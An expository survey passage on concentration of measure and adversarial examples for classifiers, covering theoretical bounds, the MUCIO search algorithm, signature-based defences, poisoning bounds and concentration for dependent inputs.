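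### Errors that keep the correct label

Several papers exclude changes that alter the correct label. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) argues that such changes shouldn't count as adversarial, and that counting them creates the illusion of a trade-off between robustness and accuracy. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) also excludes them by definition. In *The Fourth Quadrant* (2026), the correct label depends on only one direction in the space of inputs, and the adversary may move only at right angles to it, so the label stays the same.

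Under a rule like this, about half of all sequences in the last example have no adversarial examples at any distance, because that classifier makes only one kind of mistake. The expansion bounds apply to any set, so we can apply them separately to the errors within each class. Suppose two classes are equally likely and a classifier of 10,000 fair bits has an initial error of 1%, half of it in each class. Then 99% of inputs are within about 258 flips of an error with the same correct label as their own, compared with 233 for an error of any kind. With 1,000 equally likely classes and the errors spread evenly among them, the distance is about 427 flips. The conclusion still holds under the stricter definition, at somewhat larger distances, as long as the classifier makes a non-negligible share of mistakes in every class.

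The instability of the correct label is a bigger problem for the usual security interpretation, which assumes that a small budget allows only changes that make no difference to a person. An adversary who can flip 129 of 10,000 fair bits can usually change the input's correct label. An observer who knows that x′ is within the budget of x therefore knows little about whether the two should have the same label, and a classifier that always gave them the same label would often be wrong.

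One reply is that a wrong classification is an error however it came about. A virus scanner, for example, has to judge the file it receives. If an attacker adds a few malicious bytes to a harmless program and the scanner still passes it, the scanner has failed, even though the correct label changed. This supports the error-region definition. But if a classifier has to recover what a handwritten form said before someone smudged it, the original label is the right standard, and no classifier can meet that standard for labels as unstable as these.

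Trained networks also make errors like the scanner's. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) calls them invariance-based adversarial examples, because the classifier fails to respond to a change that matters. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels, and some networks still classified it as a 3. They altered 100 digits in this way, changing as few pixels as they could, and in 55 cases more than 70% of human labellers agreed on a new digit.

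Tramèr and colleagues also tested a network that was mathematically guaranteed to keep its correct answer on 87% of test digits under any change of up to 0.4 of the brightness range per pixel. On digits that the researchers had redrawn by hand within that limit, the network agreed with people only 12% of the time. The guarantee held, but it covered pictures that no longer showed the same digit. A distance measure that always placed inputs of the same class closer together than inputs of different classes would avoid this problem. However, Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a measure is as hard as the classification task itself, because one could use it to label any input by its nearest labelled example.

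### Digital images and human perception

Dai and Gifford (2021), in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, prove a bound for every possible way of sorting digital pictures into classes. They consider all pictures of s × s pixels and count each one once. Take any class that contains at most half of them. For every t > 0, fewer than a fraction

2 · exp(−2t²)

of the pictures in the class keep their label under every change of up to ts + 2 pixels.

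For pictures of 224 × 224 pixels, this means that more than 99% of the class is within 366 pixel changes of another class, or 0.7% of the pixels. At least half of the class is within 188 changes. The bound applies to every class except possibly one, because only one class can contain more than half of all pictures.

Counting every picture once is the same as drawing all the brightness values independently and uniformly, which gives another product distribution. Unlike the earlier bounds, this one applies within each class, however small. The earlier bounds leave out a share δ of all inputs, which could include the whole of a very rare class.

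To prove the bound, Dai and Gifford take the pictures in a class that are farther than ts + 2 pixel changes from any other class. Expanding this set by that distance keeps it inside the class, so it never exceeds half of all pictures. A version of Harper's theorem for coordinates with many values shows that this expansion multiplies the set's size by more than exp(2t²)/2, so the original set must be a small part of the class.

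They also show that the order of magnitude can't be improved. If a classifier checks whether a picture's total brightness exceeds half the maximum, most pictures in at least one of its classes need a number of changes proportional to s to be classified differently.

The proof makes no assumption about how the classifier works, so Dai and Gifford apply it to people. They imagine someone in a room who labels pictures on a screen and keeps a record so that the same picture always gets the same label. If the person leaves pictures of random static unlabelled, the labelled pictures make up less than half of all possible pictures. Nearly all the labelled pictures must then differ by only a few hundred pixels from one the person would not label, or would label differently. Dai and Gifford connect this with line drawings. Drawing a parachute over a photograph, or even over static, changes few pixels,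 but people recognise the parachute. They conclude that a computer vision system that matched human perception should not be robust to every small change.

The result is weak because it counts all possible pictures, and almost all of them look like static. Dai and Gifford exclude any class containing more than half of all possible pictures for this reason, but smaller classes have the same problem. A network's "cat" class consists mainly of static that the network happens to label "cat". Even among pictures that a person would call a cat, those so noisy that the person can barely recognize the cat vastly outnumber the clean ones. Photographs are such a tiny fraction of any class that all of them could be in the 1% that the bound leaves out.

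## Finding the nearby error in polynomial time

By the theorem about classifiers, almost every input has an error nearby, but the proof gives no practical way to find one. Checking every input within the budget is infeasible, because a string of 10,000 bits has more than 10⁵⁸⁰ others within 304 changes. Random guessing fails too. A median sequence of 10,000 coin flips needs 116 heads turned into tails before the coin tester makes a mistake. If an adversary turns over 304 coins at random, the number of heads typically changes by about 17 and is as likely to rise as to fall. The chance that it falls by 116 is less than one in ten billion. With a million coins and a budget of 3,035, the corresponding chance is less than one in 10⁹⁰.

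Anyone who knows how the coin tester works can turn heads into tails, but a method that works against every classifier can't rely on knowing how a particular one works.

### What the adversary may ask

In computational concentration, an efficient algorithm has to find the nearby point that the theorem guarantees. The adversary starts with a random input x and tries to change it into a member of a target set A, which has probability at least ε. The adversary has no description of A. It can only test whether a chosen input belongs to A (a membership query) and draw fresh random inputs from the product distribution. For all but a fraction δ of inputs, the algorithm must return a member of A within a small Hamming distance of x, in time polynomial in n, 1/ε and 1/δ.

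The running time has to depend on 1/ε because it takes about 1/ε random draws to find even one member of an arbitrary set of probability ε. The existence theorem shows that most inputs are near even sets of probability exp(−200), which no efficient search of this kind could find.

### Coin tossing and the first algorithm

The first efficient algorithm came from cryptography. In a collective coin-tossing protocol, n parties each send a message, and the messages together determine a bit, which should be fair even if an adversary takes over some of the parties. Yael Kalai, Ilan Komargodski and Ran Raz showed that an adversary who takes over about √n parties can almost fix the bit. If the messages are the coordinates of an input and the bit is 1 when the input is in the error region, fixing the bit at 1 means causing an error.

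Their attack doesn't carry over directly. It takes exponential time, and the adversary can't always choose which way to push the bit, because it has to pick a party before seeing that party's message. Suppose that each of 10,000 parties has a small chance of sending a veto, and that the bit is 1 if nobody does, which happens half the time. Controlling 100 parties chosen before seeing their messages raises the chance of a 1 only to about 50.3%. An adversary who sees each message before deciding whether to replace it can replace all the vetoes, since there is less than one on average.

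Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, let the adversary see each coordinate's value before deciding whether to replace it, which makes sense when the adversary is altering a known input. The adversary goes through the coordinates in order. At each stage, let p be the probability of ending in A if the coordinates handled so far stay as they are and the rest are random. If some value of the next coordinate would raise p by at least a fixed amount τ, or its current value would lower p by at least τ, the adversary replaces it with the value that makes p largest.

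After the last coordinate, p is either 0 or 1. Only the unchanged coordinates can drag it down to 0. Each of them moves p by less than τ, so together they typically move it by at most about τ√n. To keep this below the starting value ε, the adversary has to choose τ of order ε/√n. But then a replacement may raise p by as little as τ, and getting to 1 can take about √n/ε replacements. The exact bound on the average number is

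(2/ε) · √(n ln(2/δ)).

This bound is of order √n for constant ε, but the factor 1/ε makes it large when ε is small. If ε and δ are both 1%, the bound exceeds the number of coordinates until n reaches about 212,000. The method also gives no useful bound for sets whose probability shrinks like 1/√n or faster, because the bound then allows the adversary to replace the whole input. The proof's bound on the running time grows like n¹².

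### MUCIO

Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2019), in *Computational Concentration of Measure*, removed the factor 1/ε by looking at ratios of probabilities instead of differences. They call their algorithm MUCIO, for "multiplicative conditional influence optimizer". Let p be the same probability as before, and let p* be the largest value it could have after the next coordinate. For a fixed λ > 0, the rule is:

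1. If p* ≥ exp(λ) · p, give the coordinate the value that leads to p*, whatever its present value.
2. Otherwise, if the present value would lower the probability to exp(−λ) · p or less, make the same replacement.
3. Otherwise, leave the coordinate alone.

Under this rule p never reaches 0, because a fall to 0 always triggers a replacement. So p must be 1 after the last coordinate, and the altered input is in A.

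To count the replacements, follow ln(1/p), which starts at ln(1/ε) and ends at 0. A replacement under rule 1 lowers it by at least λ. If rule 1 doesn't apply, the present value of the coordinate multiplies p by a random factor with mean 1. Count any factor below exp(−λ) as exp(−λ). The logarithm of the factor then lies in an interval of length 2λ, and by Hoeffding's lemma its mean is at least −λ²/2. The coordinate therefore raises ln(1/p) by at most λ²/2 on average. Whenever rule 2 applies, the replacement saves a further λ, because p stays at least where it was instead of falling by a factor of exp(λ). Adding up all n coordinates gives

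λ · (average number of replacements) ≤ ln(1/ε) + nλ²/2.

With the best λ, the average is at most √(2n ln(1/ε)), which is about 303 for 10,000 coordinates and ε = 1%. This bound is exactly twice the one McDiarmid's inequality gives for the mean distance to A.

A similar argument covers almost every input separately. Let K be the number of replacements so far, and follow exp(λK)/p. It starts at 1/ε, grows by a factor of at most exp(λ²) per coordinate on average, and ends at exp(λK) because p is then 1. Markov's inequality, with λ = k/(2n), gives

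Pr[K ≥ k] ≤ exp(−k²/(4n)) / ε.

Talagrand's induction gives the same formula for the distance to A, but without the 4. Searching efficiently therefore costs a factor of 2, and for all but a fraction δ of inputs the number of changes is at most

b = 2 · √(n · (ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))).

The paper's final choice of budget multiplies the two logarithms, but its analysis gives their sum, which matches its main theorem. The table compares the bounds for ε = δ = 1%.

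| Coordinates | Changes that are enough | Changes with MUCIO | Average changes with the 2018 algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 304 | 607 | No useful bound |
| 1,000,000 | 3,035 | 6,070 | 460,000 |
| 100,000,000 | 30,349 | 60,697 | 4,600,000 |

The same analysis applies to coin-tossing protocols, even if later messages depend on earlier ones. With 10,000 parties, an adversary who replaces at most 607 messages can raise the probability of an outcome from 1% to 99%.

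### A vote among five people

Suppose five people vote 0 or 1 by tossing fair coins, and the adversary wants a majority of 1s. Here n = 5 and ε = 1/2, so the best λ for the average is about 0.53. Rule 1 then applies if some choice multiplies p by at least 1.69, and rule 2 applies if the actual vote would multiply it by 0.59 or less.

Let the votes be 0, 0, 1, 0, 0. If the first vote stays 0, at least three of the other four must be 1, which has probability 5/16, or 31.25%. This is 0.625 times the starting probability of 50%, so the adversary doesn't change the vote. The table shows all five steps.

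| Vote | Cast as | p before | p if the vote is 1 | p if the vote is 0 | Action | p after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 68.75% | 31.25% | Keep | 31.25% |
| 2 | 0 | 31.25% | 50% | 12.5% | Change to 1 (rule 2) | 50% |
| 3 | 1 | 50% | 75% | 25% | Keep | 75% |
| 4 | 0 | 75% | 100% | 50% | Keep | 50% |
| 5 | 0 | 50% | 100% | 0% | Change to 1 (rule 1) | 100% |

The votes are now 0, 1, 1, 0, 1. The adversary has changed two of them, which is the fewest possible.

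The adversary makes some unnecessary changes because it handles each vote without looking at the later ones. If the votes are 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, the adversary changes the second vote even though the 1s already have a majority. Over all 32 possible lists of votes, MUCIO makes 27 changes in total, when 23 would be enough.

### Estimating the probabilities

With thousands of coordinates and an unknown set A, the adversary can't calculate p exactly. It estimates p by keeping the coordinates handled so far, drawing the rest at random many times, and counting how often the result belongs to A. If a coordinate has too many possible values to try them all, it tries a random selection.

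Small probabilities are hard to estimate this way, since it takes about 1/p draws to see a single success. Etesami and colleagues therefore have the adversary give up if p falls far below ε. The unchanged coordinates can lower p only gradually, and a version of Azuma's inequality shows that they rarely lower it that far.

The algorithm runs in time polynomial in n/(εδ) but is still impractical. For 10,000 coordinates and ε = δ = 1%, the settings in the proof require more than 10³⁰ random draws per coordinate. Practical attacks on trained networks use different methods, which usually rely on knowledge of the network.

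### Why the search has to look far away

MUCIO tests inputs that the adversary could never return because they are outside the budget. At the first coordinate, the random completions are almost unrelated to x, and for fair bits they differ from it in about half of all places. Etesami and colleagues prove that any efficient method must test inputs outside the budget.

Their proof uses inputs made of n fair bits. For each coordinate, a hidden coin toss determines whether a 1 counts as a vote for or against the adversary, and A is the set of inputs on which the adversary wins or ties. On a constant fraction of inputs, the adversary loses by a margin of order √n. Suppose the adversary starts from such an input x and lists polynomially many inputs to test, all within Hamming distance n^(1−c) of x for some constant c > 0. The adversary doesn't know which way any coordinate counts, so the changes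 mostly cancel and move the margin by about the square root of their number, which is far less than √n. The chance that any input on the list belongs to A is therefore negligible, and no such list can work for every set.

Choosing each query based on earlier answers doesn't help the adversary if all the queries stay within the budget. The search ends at the first "yes", so every earlier answer is "no". The adversary can therefore assume that each answer will be "no" and list the same queries in advance.

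Distant queries are more informative because about half of them get a "yes". With 10,000 bits, fixing one vote raises or lowers the probability of winning by about 0.4 percentage points. An adversary can detect this change with tens of thousands of random completions, and so find out which way the vote counts.

### Means, unequal costs and other distances

MUCIO also leads to an algorithmic form of McDiarmid's inequality. If a function f changes by at most 1 when one coordinate changes, Etesami and colleagues show how to bring f within 1 of its mean by changing √n coordinates, up to logarithmic factors.

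For an input with f above the mean, the target set consists of all inputs with f ≤ Ef + 1/2. McDiarmid's inequality gives this set probability at least 1 − exp(−1/(2n)), which is about one in 20,000 for 10,000 coordinates. The 2018 algorithm can't handle such a small set, but MUCIO reaches it from 99% of inputs with at most about 762 changes. If f ends up more than 1 below its mean, the adversary undoes the changes one at a time until f is within 1 of the mean. The task is trivial when f is the number of heads, but the algorithm is useful when nobody understands how f responds to its coordinates.

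The bound still holds if coordinates have different weights in the Hamming distance, as long as the squares of the weights add up to n. A coordinate's weight can also depend on the values of the earlier coordinates. In Talagrand's convex distance inequality, however, the weights can depend on the entire input. Etesami and colleagues left open whether that inequality has an algorithmic version.

They also extend the method to Gaussian inputs by representing each Gaussian number as a block of coin tosses with a suitable number of heads. This works well if distance is the sum of the sizes of all changes. For Euclidean distance, they guarantee only a distance of about the fourth root of n, times logarithmic factors, although a distance of 4.65 is enough to get from 1% to 99% in any number of dimensions.

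### Who supplies the correct labels

To attack a classifier, the adversary takes A to be the error region E. Answering a membership query for an input y then requires both the classifier's answer, which the adversary can get by running it, and the correct label c(y). Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, point out that the correct label may be impossible to compute efficiently, even when random inputs are easy to draw.

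This is a serious limitation because an adversary who could look up the correct label of any input would already have the perfect classifier that the defender is trying to build. Human labellers could not supply the labels instead, because the algorithm needs far too many. If the inputs are pictures with independent pixels, most of the queries would also look like static.

Mahloujifar and Mahmoody note that their method also works when the adversary only wants to change the classifier's prediction, including to a chosen label. Such attacks don't need correct labels, because membership in the target set depends only on the classifier h. If h gives some label to 0.1% of inputs with 150,528 independent coordinates, MUCIO can obtain that label for 99% of inputs by changing at most about 2,630 coordinates, roughly twice the earlier bound of 1,310.

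### Hardness as a defence

MUCIO shows that a defender can't rely on the search being hard when the coordinates are independent and the adversary can test membership. Garg and colleagues show that a hard search can protect a classifier when the coordinates depend on each other.

Garg and colleagues' defence uses digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can produce a valid signature for a given message, but anyone can check it with the matching public key. They start with any classifier that is vulnerable to small changes. To each input x they attach a short signature of x and the public key for checking it, using a fresh pair of keys for every input. If the signature is valid, the new classifier returns the old classifier's label for x. Otherwise it reports tampering, which counts as a failure for the adversary.

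An adversary who alters x needs a valid signature for the altered version, and forging one is infeasible by assumption. The adversary could also substitute their own key pair. To prevent this, Garg and colleagues store the public key in an error-correcting code, so that replacing it requires changing a constant fraction of the stored key. An efficient adversary who can't make that many changes therefore can't raise the error noticeably above its initial level. An adversary with unlimited time can still find a nearby adversarial example by altering x in a few places and trying every possible signature until one works, and the total number of changes is small because the signature is short.

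Some systems can't refuse to answer. A car has to react to a traffic sign even if the picture looks suspicious. For this case Garg and colleagues construct a problem in which the label itself depends on a signature. Inputs with label 1 contain many copies of a valid signature, inputs with label 0 contain many copies of an invalid one, and the classifier answers 1 if it finds any valid copy. To turn a 1 into a 0, the adversary would have to spoil every copy. To turn a 0 into a 1, the adversary needs only one valid signature, but has to forge it. An efficient adversary almost never succeeds, while one with unlimited time succeeds on all inputs with label 0, which are half of the total. (Success here means a wrong answer for the original input.)

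These results don't contradict MUCIO, because a signature depends on the rest of the input. MUCIO handles dependent messages in coin tossing, but there the parties who speak after a replacement respond to the new message. The equivalent here would be a signer willing to sign the altered input.

Garg and colleagues also prove a converse. They assume that inputs are easy to draw, that distances are easy to check, and that adversaries with unlimited time succeed noticeably more often than efficient ones. For each input, they write a logical formula whose solutions are exactly the adversarial examples within the budget. Combining many such formulas gives puzzles that almost always have a solution, but efficient algorithms almost never find one. A defence of this type therefore requires that some problems in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, are hard on average and not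 just in the worst case.

Both constructions depend on signatures that someone has built into the inputs. An ordinary photograph contains nothing comparable, and Garg and colleagues leave open whether computational hardness can protect image classification.

### Attacks on training data

The existence theorem also covers poisoning attacks, where the input is a whole training set. Mahloujifar and colleagues prove that an adversary can raise the probability of a bad outcome from 1% to 99% by replacing 679 of 50,000 training examples, or 1.4%. The adversary needs at most about 340 replacements on average to cause the outcome every time. The new examples all have correct labels, because the adversary only uses examples that could have occurred without an attack.

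The outcome could be a wrong answer for one particular photograph or an overall error rate above some threshold. If training involves random choices, the outcome could be that the algorithm gets the photograph wrong in more than half of its runs on the same training set.

The figure of 679 assumes that the adversary sees the entire training set before replacing anything. With MUCIO, the adversary can decide whether to replace each example as it arrives, without knowing the later ones. The budget then doubles to about 1,357 replacements, or 2.7% of the set. The adversary must also be able to run the learning algorithm, draw fresh examples with correct labels, and check whether the bad outcome has occurred. Correct labels are easier to get here than in an attack on the finished classifier, because the adversary needs them only for ordinary examples.

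The computation would be enormous, however, because every membership query requires training a model on a complete training set. Even with 1,000 queries for each of the 50,000 examples, the adversary would have to train 50 million models.

Etesami and colleagues explain that these attacks do not conflict with robust statistics, a field that has produced efficient learning methods that tolerate a fraction of corrupted data. These methods either estimate the parameters of a distribution or limit a classifier's overall error rate, and an attack that makes a model misclassify one photograph may hardly affect that rate.

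If the bad outcome is a high overall error rate, the attack and the defence concern the same quantity, but they are still compatible. The attack amplifies an outcome that already has some probability without tampering, so a strong defence has to make that probability extremely small. Suppose a method keeps its error rate below the threshold at least half the time, even after an adversary replaces any 2,500 of the 50,000 examples. McDiarmid's inequality then implies that, when no examples are replaced, the chance of the error rate exceeding the threshold is less than one in 10⁹⁰.

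## What happens when the inputs are not independent

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar brightness, and each word in a sentence depends on the words around it. The bounds so far don't cover such inputs, because their proofs assume independent coordinates. If the coordinates depend on each other strongly enough, many inputs can be far from even a large error region.

### Repeated bits

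Suppose we toss 100 fair coins and write each result 100 times in a row. The input has 10,000 coordinates, as before, but only 100 of them are independent. A new version of the coin tester takes a majority vote within each block of 100 copies, counting ties as heads. It answers "biased" if at most 38 of the 100 blocks come out heads, which happens about 1% of the time.

An adversary now has to change 51 copies to turn a block of heads into tails. A median input has 50 blocks of heads, and 12 of them have to change, so the adversary needs 12 × 51 = 612 changes.

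| Input and classifier | Changes from 1% error to 50% | Changes from 1% error to 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 independent bits, counting heads | 116 (1.2%) | 233 (2.3%) |
| 100 bits copied 100 times, majority in each block | 612 (6.1%) | 1,173 (11.7%) |
| 100 bits copied 100 times, reading only the first copy | 12 (0.12%) | 23 (0.23%) |

With more copies of the same 100 bits, the shares in the second row stay at about 6% and 12% instead of shrinking. The last row shows that repetition doesn't protect a classifier that makes no use of it.

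Shafahi and colleagues prove a similar result for pictures. They enlarge the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset, which are 28 pixels wide, by replacing each pixel with a square of s × s identical pixels. If every classifier of the original digits has adversarial examples within Euclidean distance r for some share of a class, then every classifier of the enlarged digits has them within distance sr for the same share, and the converse also holds. The proof turns a classifier for one size into a classifier for the other by enlarging the small picture or averaging each square of the large one. Under Hamming distance, averaging fails because a single changed pixel shifts the average, but taking the median of each square works and gives a bound that is weaker by a factor of about two.

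In experiments, ordinary networks became easier to fool as the digit images got larger. As the theorem predicts, networks trained on adversarial examples tolerated perturbations about twice as large each time the image width doubled. The ordinary networks' extra weakness therefore came from their training, not the number of pixels.

### Two classes with a gap between them

Now suppose an input has 1,000 bits and comes from one of two equally likely classes. Each bit is 1 with probability 0.6 in class A and 0.4 in class B. The bits are independent within a class. The correct label is the class the input came from.

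When the two classes are pooled, the bits are dependent, because a 1 makes class A more likely and so makes other 1s more likely. The correlation between any two bits is only 0.04, but there are so many pairs that the number of ones has a standard deviation of about 101, compared with 16 for independent fair bits. The count clusters around 400 and 600 and is almost never near its mean of 500.

The set of inputs with at least 500 ones has probability one half. If the bits were independent, at most 0.5% of inputs could be more than 70 changes away from a set that large. Here about 49% are, because a typical input from class B has 400 ones and is therefore 100 changes away.

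A majority vote takes advantage of the gap, so an adversary has to change about 100 of a typical input's 1,000 bits, or 10%, before the vote gives the wrong class. With 10,000 bits, the margin would be about 1,000, still 10%. If the 1,000 bits were instead independent and fair, then for any two equally likely classes, at least half of each class would be within about 11 flips of the other.

The theorem about classifiers still holds inside each class, where the bits are independent. If inputs from class A are on average 100 changes away from the nearest input that the classifier labels B, the classifier can misclassify at most exp(−2 · 100²/1,000) = e^−20 of the class, or two in a billion. Majority vote is within this bound, since it is wrong on about one in ten billion inputs. A classifier that is wrong on about 1% of class A can't have an average margin of more than 48 changes in that class.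 The gap between the classes makes an extremely low error rate possible even though both labels are common, but errors still limit the average margin.

### Weakly dependent coordinates

Concentration still holds if the dependence is weak. *Concentration Inequalities for Dependent Random Variables via the Martingale Method* (Kontorovich and Ramanan, 2008) measures dependence by how much the distribution of later coordinates changes with the value of an earlier one. With the first i − 1 coordinates fixed, each value of coordinate i gives a distribution for the coordinates from j onwards. The mixing coefficient ηᵢⱼ is the largest possible total variation distance between the distributions for two values of coordinate i. Total variation distance is the largest difference in the probability that two distributions give to any event.

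Let Hᵢ = 1 + ηᵢ,ᵢ₊₁ + … + ηᵢ,ₙ, and let H be the largest of these sums. If each coordinate has at most countably many values and f changes by at most 1 when one coordinate changes, then

Pr[|f − Ef| ≥ t] ≤ 2 · exp(−t² / (2nH²)).

The proof uses the Doob martingale again. Revealing coordinate i can directly change the expected value of f by up to 1. It also changes the conditional distribution of the later coordinates, which adds at most the sum of the mixing coefficients. If the coordinates are independent, the mixing coefficients are zero, so H = 1 and the bound reduces to Azuma's.

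Kontorovich and Raginsky (2016), in *Concentration of Measure without Independence*, recover McDiarmid's exponent by working with the range of each step. Since Hᵢ limits the range of step i, all but a fraction δ of inputs are within

b = H · √(n/2) · (√ln(1/ε) + √ln(1/δ))

of any set of probability ε. Dependence multiplies the old budget by H.

H is easy to bound for a Markov chain, in which each coordinate depends on the past only through the coordinate just before it. Let θ be the largest total variation distance between the distributions of the next coordinate for two values of the present one. Kontorovich (2007), in *Obtaining Measure Concentration from Markov Contraction*, shows that the influence of a coordinate shrinks by a factor of θ at each step, so that ηᵢⱼ ≤ θ^(j−i) and H ≤ 1/(1 − θ). Marton had published the first inequality for such chains in 1996. If M is the median of f, it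 has the form

Pr[|f − M| > t] ≤ 2 · exp(−(2/n) · ((1 − θ)t − √(n ln 2/2))²).

(Kontorovich prints √(ln 2/(2n)) for the last term, which is correct only when distances are divided by n.)

For example, let the first of 10,000 bits be a fair coin toss, and let each later bit repeat the previous one with some fixed probability. The table gives the general budget for ε = δ = 1%. The last column shows roughly how many changes an adversary needs if the classifier errs on the 1% of inputs with the fewest ones.

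| Chance of repeating the previous bit | θ | General bound | Needed for the fewest ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 304 | 233 |
| 75% | 0.5 | 607 | 403 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 1,518 | 698 |
| 95% | 0.9 | 3,035 | 1,014 |
| 99% | 0.98 | No useful bound | 2,315 |

For any fixed θ below 1, both columns grow like √n, so the share of the input that an adversary has to change goes to zero. But the general bound weakens quickly as the bits become more alike. At 99%, identical bits come in runs averaging 100, much like the repeated bits, and the bound exceeds the length of the input.

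For the repeated bits themselves, H is 100, because the first copy in a block determines the other 99. Multiplying 304 by 100 gives a bound of 30,400 changes, which is useless because there are only 10,000 bits. Kontorovich and Raginsky also have a version that treats each block as one coordinate, and it gives 3,035 changes. This is less than 10,000, but nearly three times what the adversary needs against the majority vote.

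The two-class mixture is a harder case because changing its first bit moves the probability of class A from 40% to 60%, which affects every later bit equally. H is therefore about 200 for 1,000 bits, and the bound is useless. For the bound to be useful, the influence of a coordinate must fade with distance, and small correlations between pairs do not guarantee that.

Pixels have no natural order in which to reveal them. For such inputs, Kontorovich and Raginsky use a condition due to Roland Dobrushin, which limits how much a change in one coordinate can affect another when all the rest stay fixed. Suppose each pixel of a 10,000-pixel picture depends directly only on its four neighbours, and changing one neighbour shifts its distribution by at most 0.1 in total variation. The budget for ε = δ = 1% then rises from 304 to 506. If the shift can be as large as 0.25, the bound no longer applies.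 Physicists use the same condition to rule out phase transitions, where a large system can settle into more than one overall state, as the two-class mixture can.

Talagrand's convex distance inequality has versions for dependent coordinates too. *Concentration inequalities with exchangeable pairs*, a doctoral thesis, states Marton's version for Markov chains with θ < 1:

E exp((1 − θ)² · d_T(X, A)²/4) ≤ 1/P(A).

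If ε = δ = 1% and θ = 0.5, this doubles the convex distance from 6.07 to about 12.1, for any number of coordinates. Paul-Marie Samson proved a related inequality in 2000 for convex functions of coordinates between 0 and 1, using the square roots of the mixing coefficients. Kontorovich points out that Samson's inequality can't be compared directly with the bounds for Hamming distance, because it uses a different distance and requires convexity.

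### A limit on the density instead of independence

Shafahi and colleagues consider inputs with n coordinates between 0 and 1. The coordinates can depend on each other in any way, as long as the probability density of each class never exceeds some number U. A uniform distribution has U = 1, and a class that favours some inputs over others has a larger U.

Take a class to which the classifier assigns at most half the volume of the cube. A random input from this class is either misclassified already or can be given another label by changing at most b coordinates, with probability at least

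1 − 2U · exp(−b²/n).

The theorem uses the corrupted-instance definition, so it covers perfect classifiers too.

The proof first bounds the volume of the safe inputs, then their probability. The region with other labels fills at least half the cube. By Talagrand's induction bound for uniform inputs, the points more than b changes away from this region have a total volume of at most 2 · exp(−b²/n). All safe inputs are among these points. Since the density is at most U, the probability of a safe input is at most 2U · exp(−b²/n).

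For Euclidean distance r, the corresponding probability is at least 1 − U · exp(−2πr²)/(2πr). If U = 1, a distance of 0.71 is enough for 99% of the class in any number of dimensions.

The next table gives the number of changes that the Hamming version needs to cover 99% of a class with 10,000 coordinates.

| Largest density U | Changes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 231 |
| 10⁶ | 438 |
| 10¹⁰⁰ | 1,535 |
| 2^10,000 | 8,329 |
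| e^10,000 | No useful bound |

The bound depends on U only through its logarithm, so it can remain useful when the density is large. But densities in high dimensions are often exponentially large. If U = exp(κn), the lower bound on the probability is negative for every budget below √κ · n, so the theorem gives no guarantee for an adversary who can change only a small share of the coordinates.

A small bias in each coordinate is enough to reach this point. If each 1 in the two-class mixture is replaced with a random number from the upper half of the interval, and each 0 with one from the lower half, the largest density of class A is 1.2 in each coordinate and 1.2^1,000 overall, or about e^182. The theorem's bound for 99% of the class is then 434 changes, although 136 are enough against a majority vote. A class confined to a lower-dimensional surface, as when some pixels are exact copies of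 others, has infinite density. For that case, Shafahi and colleagues suggest adding a little random noise to every pixel, which gives the class a positive volume, and looking for adversarial examples of the noisy pictures.

When U is large, this argument can't rule out a robust classifier, but one may still not exist. A tall, narrow spike in a class's density can make U large while containing hardly any of the class's probability.

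### Localized classes

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, conclude that if a robust classifier exists, at least one class must have nearly all its probability in a set of very small volume. They call such a class "concentrated". In a follow-up, *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization*, Pal, Vidal and Sulam (2024) changed the word to "localized" to avoid confusion with concentration of measure.

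A distribution can be both localized and concentrated under Hamming distance. Suppose the coordinates of class A are independent and uniform between 0 and 1/2, and those of class B are independent and uniform between 1/2 and 1. Each class fills only 2^−n of the cube, so both are localized. Halving the range of a coordinate doesn't affect Hamming distance, so each class on its own is as concentrated as the uniform distribution on the whole cube. A classifier that checks whether most coordinates are below 1/2 makes no errors, and an adversary has to change about half the coordinates to fool it.

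The 2023 theorem concerns inputs in a ball of radius 1, at some distance from its edge. Suppose that with probability at least 1 − δ, a classifier gives the correct label to a random input and to everything within Euclidean distance r of it. Then for some class k there is a set S that contains at least 1 − δ of the class and has volume

Vol(S) ≤ Vol(A) · exp(−nr),

where A is the region the classifier labels k. If there are K equally likely classes, this holds for every class with Kδ in place of δ.

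The set S consists of the points in A that are at least r away from points with other labels. Adding a ball of radius r to S gives a set that fits inside A. By the Brunn–Minkowski inequality, the n-th root of this set's volume is at least the sum of the n-th roots of the volumes of S and the ball. Since A fits inside the unit ball, the volume of S is at most (1 − r)ⁿ times the volume of A, and (1 − r)ⁿ is less than exp(−nr).

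The 2024 version for Hamming distance uses the unit cube and Talagrand's bound. If the classifier withstands b changes with probability at least 1 − δ, some class has at least 1 − δ of its probability in a set of volume at most

exp(−b²/n) / (1 − Vol(A)).

This is the argument of Shafahi and colleagues in reverse. With 10,000 coordinates, withstanding 1,000 changes requires a class to lie in a volume of order e^−100, but withstanding 100 changes gives only a factor of e^−1, which is hardly localization. The condition also does not constrain a classifier that gives the same label everywhere, since 1 − Vol(A) is then zero. Such a classifier can be quite robust. If 95% of pictures show dogs and 5% show cats, always answering "dog" gives a robust accuracy of 95%.

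People recognise most photographs even after a few pixels have changed. Pal and colleagues infer from this that natural images are localized, but this doesn't establish how localized they are.

The second theorem requires the classes to be separated as well as localized, because localization alone would allow them all to occupy the same small set, which could rule out a robust classifier. Suppose each class k has a set Sₖ that contains at least 1 − δ of its probability, and a random input from class k has probability at most γ of being within 2r of the set of any other class. Then there is a classifier that, with probability at least 1 − δ − γ, gives the correct label to a random input and everything within distance r of it. The 2023 paper proves this for Euclidean distance, and the 2024 paper for any distance, including Hamming distance.

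The classifier assigns the label k to every point that is within distance r of Sₖ and more than r from every other set. If an input is in Sₖ and more than 2r from the other sets, an adversary who moves it by at most r can't change its label.

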